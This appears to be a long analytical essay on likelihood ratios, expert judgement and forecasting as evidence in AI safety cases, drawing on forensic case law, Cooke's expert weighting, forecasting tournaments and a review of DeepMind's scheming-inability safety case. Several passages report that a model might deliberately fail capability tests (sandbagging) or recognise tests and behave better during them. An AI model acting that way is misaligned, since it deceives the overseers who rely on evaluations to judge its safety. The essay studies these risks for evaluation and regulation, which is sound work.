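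A textbook analysis assumes that the index within any pane follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.00004, and that panes in general resemble those in the survey. A rough calculation on these assumptions gives a likelihood ratio of about 200. The ratio is this high because fragments from one pane would often differ this little, whereas fewer than 1% of the panes in the survey have the same index as the window to four decimal places.

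The survey is also consistent with other assumptions. Lund and Iyer use a standard statistical test that accepts any distribution whose cumulative curve stays within about three percentage points of the survey's. One distribution that passes puts nearly 6% of all panes at exactly the average index of these fragments. Under that distribution, the match is much less remarkable, and the same rough calculation gives a ratio of about 16. Lund and Iyer accept that an analyst might find this distribution unrealistic, but they think analysts who have chosen a plausibility test should consider every distribution that passes it, because otherwise they are changing the test as they go.

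Lund and Iyer recommend arranging the assumptions an analyst could make in a "lattice", with the weakest at the top. For variation within a pane, the top level allows any continuous distribution. Below it are distributions that have a single peak or are symmetrical, then those that are both, then a family of bell-like curves, and at the bottom a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. The analyst calculates the range of likelihood ratios at each level. The range widens as the assumptions weaken, and Lund and Iyer call the result an "uncertainty pyramid". A court that sees the whole pyramid can tell how much of a ratio of 200 comes from the glass and how much from the analyst's assumptions. The glass example is only an illustration, and they say a fuller analysis would probably find even more uncertainty.

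Their second example, with computer-generated fingerprints, is closer to the problem of missing base rates. A program compared 100,000 pairs of prints from different fingers and never gave a similarity score above 36. Some pairs from the same finger scored much higher. For a score of 37, the observed frequencies give an infinite likelihood ratio, because the denominator is zero. Other distributions that fit the data give finite ratios, so the data put a lower limit on the ratio but no upper limit. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it tried to count the dangerous models that had passed its tests undetected.

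### The replies

Lund and Iyer's paper annoyed many forensic statisticians. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, reply that nobody wants courts to accept an expert's ratio without further consideration, and that lawyers often question experts about how they arrived at it. They still consider the ratio the most informative summary of the evidence, and think experts should report it in every scientific assessment of the strength of evidence, along with how they constructed it and what they based it on. This presumably includes cases where the expert has only judgement to go on.

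Morrison (2017), in *A response to: “NIST experts urge caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method”*, also calls the argument a straw man, but defends the ratio differently. If a witness says the offender was blond and the suspect is blond, the match is much stronger evidence in Beijing than in Stockholm. The expert therefore has to tell the jury which population the calculation assumes, so that the jury can decide whether it is the right one. Morrison thinks a jury can rely on the expert's ratio if tests have shown that the method performs well in similar conditions. If the tests show only fair performance, the jury can use a more cautious value.

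Morrison is much stricter than Gittelson and colleagues about ratios that rest on judgement alone. He rejects the "extreme view" that an expert's training and experience are enough to justify one, and looks instead to tests of the method, as in *Daubert*. His defence would not help a safety reviewer who had never compared their own ratios with known answers.

In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022) deny attacking a straw man. They quote an article in which the forensic statisticians Aitken and Nordgaard call a juror's use of the expert's ratio "an excellent method" of transferring information. They also quote advice that an expert tell the court "my findings multiply those odds by one thousand". These quotations show that some people do advocate that jurors use an expert's ratio, although Gittelson and colleagues do not.

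In a commentary with the same title as the original paper, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) cite a proof by the statistician I. J. Good. The proof shows that, on reasonable assumptions, any measure of the strength of evidence must depend on the likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer accept this but point out that Good considered a single judge weighing the evidence with the judge's own probabilities. Good set aside communication between two people as a more complicated problem.

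### The expert's opinion as evidence

Lund and Iyer propose instead that the juror treat the expert's statement as new evidence. The juror estimates how likely the expert would be to make that statement if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false, then divides the first probability by the second.

In their example, an expert tells a juror that two samples match. The juror knows nothing about the expert's record except that the expert is more likely to report a match when there is one. If the juror considers all such records equally plausible, the chance of a reported match is 2/3 if the samples match and 1/3 if they don't. The juror's likelihood ratio is therefore 2, however sure the expert sounds.

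Suppose the expert has taken tests with known answers and reported a match in 95% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. As the number of tests grows, the juror's ratio moves towards 0.95/0.05, or 19. It is about 10 with 20 tests of each kind and about 16 with 100 of each. Each test adds some information, but no number of tests makes the method "validated" so that the juror has to accept the expert's opinion.

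This approach also works when two experts disagree. If one gives a ratio of 5 and the other a ratio of 50 for the same evidence, putting each into Bayes' rule separately gives two different answers, and multiplying by both counts the evidence twice. A juror who instead treats both opinions as evidence can ask how often these experts disagree like this and which of them is usually right.

Lund and Iyer admit that it is hard to imagine a juror calculating any of this. They mainly want experts to tell courts how their methods have performed and what range of opinions is reasonable. Gittelson and colleagues also want experts to disclose the basis for a ratio, so the two sides differ less in practice than the tone of the debate suggests. They still disagree about what an expert should do without performance data. Gittelson and colleagues would have the expert report a ratio and explain it, while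 Lund and Iyer think a rational listener who knows little about the expert's record would give even a very strong opinion little weight.

Regulators have technical staff, so they are better able than jurors to follow Lund and Iyer's advice. They can ask the reviewer for the two probabilities behind the ratio and replace either one with their own.

### Shoeprints and *R v T*

In *R v T* (2010), an English court considered likelihood ratios calculated without good data. A jury had convicted T of murder, partly because of shoeprints. An expert from the Forensic Science Service, then England's main forensic laboratory, had testified that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the claim that T's Nike trainers had made the prints.

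Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, reconstruct how the footwear examiner reached this opinion. About 20% of the shoes the laboratory had seen had the same sole pattern, so he gave the pattern a ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. He assumed that half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. With size and damage included, the combined ratio was about 100. On the laboratory's scale, a ratio between 10 and 100 counted as "moderate support". His report included none of these calculations, and the jury never heard them.

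Under cross-examination he gave different figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole over ten years, about 3% of them in T's size, while shops had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in Britain in seven years. These figures make the trainers look far rarer:

$$\frac{300{,}000{,}000}{786{,}000\times0.03}\approx12{,}700.$$

Doubling this for wear gives a ratio of about 25,000, which is 250 times the expert's total. The periods don't quite match, and the sales figures left out counterfeits and a large retail chain, but correcting for these would probably not close the gap. The main difference is that the laboratory's shoes came from criminal investigations, where this pattern was apparently much more common than in the shops.

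The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction. The court struggled to see how a formula could be "logical", "balanced" or "robust" when the data were so uncertain and "could produce such different results" (quoted in StatsChat, 2011). It ruled that footwear examiners should not use likelihood ratios, and said that other experts should avoid them too, except in DNA and perhaps other fields with "a firm statistical base". An examiner could still say that a shoe "could have made" a mark and, in suitable cases, give a more definite opinion based on experience. According to the case summary *T, Regina v*, the examiner then had to make clear that the opinion was subjective and avoid the word "scientific".

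The judgment dismayed many forensic scientists. Berger, Buckleton and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence evaluation*, warned that parts of it could harm forensic science, and expanded on a position statement that many scientists, statisticians and lawyers had signed. Morrison (2012), in *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court*, argued that the court had misunderstood the method, which is a way of reasoning and doesn't itself depend on databases.

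Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the court's demand that experts show how they reach their conclusions. But they thought "could have made" was a poor substitute for a ratio, because it would be true even if every other shoe in the world could also have made the mark. It is like saying that a suspect could be the man a witness saw running away, since both have two legs. Jurors may also assume that the prosecution wouldn't mention the shoes unless they mattered, and so give the statement too much weight.

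The expert's handling of the damage is a good argument for publishing the ratios. The Open University explains that the prints showed damage that T's trainers didn't have. This mismatch was evidence in T's favour, so the ratio for damage should have been below 1, but the expert set it at 1. If he had said only that he had considered the damage in light of his experience, nobody could have found this mistake. The court was right that his data were poor, but its remedy lets an examiner use the same data informally, where they are harder to check.

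### DNA and the current standards

DNA evidence is less controversial because geneticists have measured how common the relevant variants are in various populations. If a profile has ten independent markers, each shared by one person in ten, a random stranger has a one in ten billion chance of matching it. Lund and Iyer expect that for a good sample from one or two people, most reasonable assumptions would lead to similar conclusions, but they would still want the expert to check this.

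Some DNA evidence comes without a statistical match probability. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal cited *R v T* and held that the lack of a reliable statistical basis does not by itself rule out an expert's opinion. It rejected the defendants' argument that, without a match probability, an expert should not be able to tell the jury how significant the DNA findings were. English courts have therefore admitted experts' judgements about the strength of evidence made without good data, while discouraging experts from expressing those judgements as ratios.

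Forensic standards have mostly accepted likelihood ratios that rest on an expert's judgement. European guidance from 2015 allows examiners to base a likelihood ratio on subjective probabilities and to express it in words. ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, gained parts on interpretation and reporting in 2025. The interpretation part uses likelihood-ratio logic and covers both statistical models and human judgement. A court can still exclude an opinion that follows the standard, and following it doesn't make a poorly supported ratio accurate.

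### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that the model didn't have what it would need.

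*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an external review of this argument, conducted with little input from DeepMind. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. For each claim about the tests, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words, on a scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

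| Claim | Confirmation from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on these tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

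The evidence was weakest for the claims that matter most for safety. A model might fail the tests because it lacks the ability, because it is bad at planning or using its tools, or because it fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that fails a short test might also do better in real use, with memory and access to company documents.

The reviewers chose not to publish point values for the likelihood ratios, partly because the probabilities would have been highly subjective. Much of the evidence also overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, for example, checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each test had a ratio of 1.5, eleven independent tests would give a combined ratio of about 86, but three would give only 3.4. More precise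 arithmetic also would not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

The two reviewers who did the weighing found it valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the review describes the outputs as "not directly useful". This is rather discouraging, since they wanted the method to work. Part of the problem may be that their scale, unlike the one in *R v T*, has no numbers attached, which makes it as ambiguous as Anthropic's ratings. "Weak confirmation" could mean a ratio of 1.5, which raises a 50% belief to 60%, or a ratio of 5, which raises it to 83%.

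Even a high ratio for these claims would not have established that the model was safe. The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's premise that causing severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth, although Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe. A regulator should therefore check what claim a likelihood ratio supports before considering its size.

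### Two reviewers and one set of tests

Suppose a model fails every test for an ability that would help someone make a biological weapon. Two reviewers agree that a model without the ability would fail them all with probability 0.95. They disagree about a model that has it. One thinks such a model would fail every test with probability 0.2, while the other, who worries more about sandbagging, says 0.6. Their likelihood ratios for the claim that the model lacks the ability are

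$$\frac{0.95}{0.2}=4.75\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.95}{0.6}\approx1.58.$$

The effect on the regulator depends on what it believed before the tests.

| Belief beforehand that the model lacks the ability | After the tests, with a ratio of 4.75 | After the tests, with a ratio of 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 15% |
| 50% | 83% | 61% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |

If the regulator starts from even odds, it will think the model probably lacks the ability if it uses one reviewer's likelihood ratio, but remain quite unsure if it uses another's. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which reviewer to believe. The separate probabilities in each ratio do show that the reviewers disagree only about how often a capable model would fail.

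Failed capability tests can provide only limited evidence that a model is incapable. The first reviewer gives a capable model a 0.2 chance of failing every test, so their likelihood ratio can't be above 5, because a probability can't exceed 1. A ratio of 1,000 would require evidence that a capable model would fail every test at most one time in a thousand. More tests of the same kind wouldn't provide that evidence, because a model that deliberately fails ten tests can deliberately fail a hundred.

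The regulator could try to measure the disputed probability. Engineers could take models that clearly have a similar but harmless ability, train them to hide it, and give them to testers who don't know which models are which. If six out of ten of these models failed every test, the regulator would have a reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.2. Morrison's question about the relevant population would still apply, because models trained to hide an ability may behave differently from one that learned to hide it on its own.

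## How accurate expert probabilities are without frequencies

If two reviewers disagree about how often a capable model would hide an ability, engineers can train some models to hide one and count how often they do. The developer's estimate of a 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is much harder to check. The only direct way is to release models and count attacks, which would take a long time.

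### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it never happens is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any value of $p$ that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The 95% upper bound on $p$ therefore solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{which gives}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

when $n$ is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

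A developer would need about 3,000 trials without an attack to support a figure of 0.1%. If a trial is one model in public use for one year, and ten similar models are in use at any time, that would take 300 years. A single attack in that time would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Supporting Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million would take 30 million trials without an attack.

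The actual record is about four years of public chatbots with no known attack of this kind. The shortcut is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year.

A developer could again get a better figure by counting conversations. A trillion conversations without an attack would give an upper bound of three in a trillion on the probability of an attack in each conversation, or 0.3% for a year with a billion conversations. This is still three times too high to support a probability of 0.1%, and it assumes that conversations with next year's more capable model will be no more dangerous than past ones.

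Experiments can check the estimates for some of the stages that lead to an attack. The only way to check the overall estimate without waiting to see what happens is to score the people who made it on other questions. This assumes that an expert's accuracy lasts over time and carries over from questions with known answers to a question without one. Researchers have fairly good evidence that accuracy lasts, but much less evidence that it carries over.

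### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of scoring experts, the Classical Model, in the 1980s. Governments and the World Health Organization have used it on subjects from nuclear accidents to food poisoning. Experts answer target questions, which are the ones the client cares about and whose answers nobody knows. They also answer calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

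*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness. American inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and 48 experts estimated how many were positive. Each expert gave a best guess and a range they considered 90% likely to contain the answer, which was 200.

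Analysts then give each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the ranges match the answers. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about one answer in ten should fall outside them. The chance that four or more out of ten would do so is 1.3%, so an expert with that result gets a very low score. The real calculation also checks whether the best guesses are too high or too low. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert who says that between 0 and 11,277 samples were positive can't be wrong, but the range is too wide to give the client any useful information.

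An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff usually get no weight. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the target questions. Averaging the ends of their ranges instead is a common mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. SaferAI avoided this by drawing one expert at random in each run of its simulation, which amounts to averaging their distributions with equal weights.

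### How much the weights help

Most experts do badly on the calibration questions. In 49 professional studies collected by Cooke and his co-authors, about three quarters of the 530 experts failed a standard test of statistical accuracy. Nearly all of these experts were chosen because somebody considered them authorities, so a reputation in a field is poor evidence that a person's probabilities are reliable.

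The best-calibrated experts may not be the most senior. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* (2024), a study of elderly patients with broken hips, only two of nine participants were well calibrated, and both were surgeons still in training. When the participants' estimates were weighted by performance, these two together received 93% of the weight. The combined estimates of a patient's risk of dying within 30 days then ranged from 12% to 51%, depending on the case, compared with 21% to 63% when all nine participants were weighted equally.

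Analysts would ideally test whether the weights improve the forecast by comparing it with the answers to the target questions. Those answers are rarely available, which is why clients consult experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used the calibration questions instead. They calculated weights from 80% of the questions in a study and tested the weighted forecast on the other 20%. They averaged the results over every possible choice of test questions, of which there are 45 when a study has ten questions and two are used for testing.

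Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. The combined score was typically 1.44 times as high. When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same questions they had used to calculate them, the ratio was 3.36, so most of the apparent gain came from fitting the weights to those questions. In a larger collection of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42.

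All of the remaining gain is in informativeness. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. Their statistical accuracy was slightly lower, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss small, because a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5.

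Weighting experts equally can give a wider range than weighting them by past performance. For many clients this is a minor drawback, but a regulator may see it differently. Suppose equal weights put the annual risk of an attack between 0.01% and 2%, and performance weights put it between 0.03% and 0.4%. If the limit is 0.5% and the regulator goes by the upper end, it would reject the model under equal weights but approve it under performance weights. It would approve the model because a few experts who had done well on other questions gave narrower ranges. The regulator should at least make the developer choose the weighting method before anyone sees the estimates.

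### Doubts about the weights

Other researchers have found smaller gains or none. The statistician Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time and predicted it using weights calculated from the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two.

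Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and they demonstrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. The coin has landed heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight and their joint forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the expert who favours heads look four times as good, which raises the joint forecast for heads to 68% and leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always leans away from the answer it has to predict. This reply seems convincing, although one reason for caution is that the method's inventor co-wrote the main studies in its favour. The data from those studies are public, so sceptics can run their own tests.

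Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that nobody can reliably measure how much an expert knows about a subject, so weighting experts unequally is unlikely to help much. Cooke might answer that his method measures how well people judge the limits of their knowledge, not the knowledge itself. But both matter for a safety case, because an expert on viruses may give honest ranges about laboratory work and still have no idea how many groups want to carry out an attack.

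The weights given to experts can also depend heavily on the choice of questions. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, analysts tested the weighting by setting aside three questions at a time. Eight experts received weight in at least one test, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the analysts set aside. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the tests support the method but not any particular set of weights, and a regulator would always be reviewing a particular set.

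They have better evidence that differences between experts are real. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the differences were only luck, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Some experts are consistently better than their colleagues at judging their own uncertainty, at least across a dozen questions answered at about the same time.

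None of this tests whether experts can recognize a 0.1% chance. The method checks ranges that should miss the true value 10% of the time, 5% on each side. An expert who is accurate about 5% chances may still be far off about 0.1% chances. If all 580 calibration questions in the 49 studies had been about events with a 0.1% chance, probably no more than one of the events would have happened.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

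The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute tried to compare experts with proven forecasters on questions about catastrophes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor found the reasons participants gave for their forecasts mostly speculative.

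Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams with people from their own group, later in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's forecasts and reasons. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It couldn't score forecasts for 2100 against the outcome, so it also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This rewards people for understanding views they disagree with, but a group could predict others' answers well and still be wrong about the risk.

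The medians for the main questions about this century are below. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight for extinction caused by AI, which has no historical parallel, but by a factor of only about two for catastrophes in general, which have a few rough ones.

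Few participants changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active and despite the prizes. The institute then tried a more intensive version, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The two groups' initial median estimates were 25% and 0.1%, the figures Lohn used as an example. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%, which narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold.

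Discussion normally helps forecasters because each knows facts the others missed. These participants ended up with much the same facts, so they probably disagreed because they started from different assumptions about how the world works. A developer could assemble a panel that agreed on 0.1% by choosing people who shared its assumptions, and a critic could assemble one that agreed just as firmly on 5%.

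### The score three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes how the participants did.

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

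These four results are not enough to conclude that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Multiplying the two groups' probabilities for all four gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour, but the results are hardly independent, since faster progress in AI explains all of them. The results on climate technology favour the other group.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
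|---|---|---|---|
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts on AI and on climate technology both expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate technology experts less accurate. The AI experts may have done better because they know more about AI, or because people tend to expect a lot from the field they work in.

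Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over the other. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains this result by noting that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

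Regulators should be wary of experts' scores on lists of unlikely events, because always predicting no change earns a good score on most such lists but also means judging every new model safe. A developer whose experts have excellent scores may have found people who judge risk well, or people who habitually expect nothing to happen.

Accuracy on near-term questions did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, although the tournament's organizers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give systematically higher or lower probabilities of extinction than the least accurate quarter.

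Short-run skill may still be relevant to long-run judgement. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and a correlation is hard to detect among people who are about equally accurate. The 38 questions also covered only three years. The next large set will have answers in 2030 and may separate the forecasters better. For now, a regulator with two experts' estimates of 0.1% and 5% can't choose between them by checking which expert did better on near-term questions.

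### AI and human-caused epidemics

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study much closer to the developer's question. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The institute also asked what the risk would be if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median answer was 1.5%. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030.

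AI had probably matched the top team within months of the forecast. The institute worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that helped design the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, performed about as well as that team. Nobody could check the probability the experts gave, but their date for this result was at least five years too late.

A safety case written in early 2025 could have cited these experts as expecting the risk to stay at 0.3% until the end of the decade. By the summer, the same experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5%. A safety case that relies on a forecast should therefore name the events that would make the forecast out of date, and the developer should have to revise the estimate when one of them happens.

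The 1.5% may not be right either. Experts who thought the capability was at least five years away were probably imagining a model better than o3 in many other ways too. If they had known that a 2025 model could pass the test, some might have concluded that passing it was less dangerous than they had assumed. Others might have decided that AI was progressing faster than they had thought and raised all their estimates.

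Experience won't settle this soon, because by the rule of three, ruling out an annual risk of 1.5% would take 200 years without such an epidemic.

The experts' views on safeguards may be more useful. They thought mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with stronger protections on AI models, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. A regulator could ask for both measures for this reason without believing any of the three percentages. However, the experts could also have misjudged how well the measures work.

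### AI forecasters

Panels of experts are slow and expensive, so developers may get estimates from AI models instead, as SaferAI did for most of its scenarios. In 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

In a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). A year earlier the professionals had won by 20 points.

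| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The best individual people still did slightly better than the AI forecasters, taking the top four places in the summer. Adding more AI forecasters did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a developer who averages many mediocre models may get a worse estimate than one who uses a few good ones.

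The Forecasting Research Institute runs its own comparison, ForecastBench. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and plans a new round. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, and the Metaculus contest, which used fresh human forecasts, also found near parity.

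Good Judgment's other complaint matters more for safety cases. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the market price. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters' median, had beaten the market price after allowing for the number of tests. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an interest rate decision, but there is no such price for an attack of a kind that has never happened.

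The Metaculus questions also differ from the developer's. Typical ones from the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by the middle of March. A forecaster can look up last year's deliveries or how long other companies took to file. Metaculus also tells its own AI forecasters, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for car deliveries, but applying it to the attack comes close to assuming the answer, since the status quo is that no such attack has happened.

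AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions, far more than a panel of experts would, and this could help in testing very small probabilities. A regulator could ask an AI forecaster how likely each of 10,000 small companies is to go bankrupt in the next month, then select the companies to which it gives a 0.1% chance. If there are 5,000 of these, about five should fail, and if 50 do, the forecaster's small probabilities are too low. But the forecaster can learn how often companies fail from the records of thousands that already have. A good score would therefore show only that its 0.1% can be trusted when it has a base rate, and the developer's estimate has none.

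## What happens when estimates are combined through an argument

A developer could find people who judge each step towards an attack well and still get a bad estimate for the whole attack, because combining their answers can introduce errors. Similarly, a safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and a regulator who is fairly confident in each one may have little reason to be confident in the conclusion.

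### Seven parts and 95% confidence

Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that if someone uses the AI model for a new type of attack, the developer will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the developer then takes the model offline within a day.

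Each of the three needs evidence, plus a "side-claim" about why that evidence is good enough, for example that a drill of the shutdown procedure resembled a real emergency. One more side-claim states that the three stages follow each other without delay. That makes seven parts, and the argument works only if all of them hold. If they are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each part. At 99.3% each, this gives

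$$0.993^7\approx0.952.$$

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, which leaves confidence of at least 95.1%.

By either method, someone who wants to be 95% confident in this fragment needs to be about 99.3% confident in every part of it. Barrett and colleagues understandably think this would be extremely difficult, since one part is a forecast that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. A complete safety case also has many more parts. With a hundred independent parts, 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 50% confidence in the whole, and reaching 95% would take about 99.95% in each.

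The researchers' illustrative figures for the seven parts ranged from 60% to 90%, and their product is 17%. The doubts about the individual parts add up to 150%, so the cautious method gives a lower bound of zero.

Barrett and colleagues point out that both methods also penalize thoroughness. Adding any uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence, so a developer who states an assumption gets a worse figure than one who makes the same assumption but leaves it unstated. A regulator that required a minimum level of confidence would give developers a reason to leave assumptions out.

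### Shared causes and second lines of argument

Multiplying is correct only if the parts are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the chance that the others fail. That is doubtful here, because the same team and budget may be responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown. Adding up doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however they are related. Confidence ranges from 95.1% if the seven parts never fail together to 99.3% if they always do.

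A shared source of doubt doesn't weaken an argument that fails if any one of its claims is false, but it greatly weakens a case built on alternative arguments. Suppose a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and also that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. Either argument would be enough. If a regulator is 90% confident in each and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%, so overall confidence is 99%. But if half of the doubt about each comes from the same 5% chance that the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, overall confidence is about 95%. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from that shared source, so a third argument with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

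Barrett and colleagues took their two methods from Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, and would instead choose the formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. Their example has three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

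| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they are related | Add up the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later claims, given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
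| All remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each independently removes doubts the others leave | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

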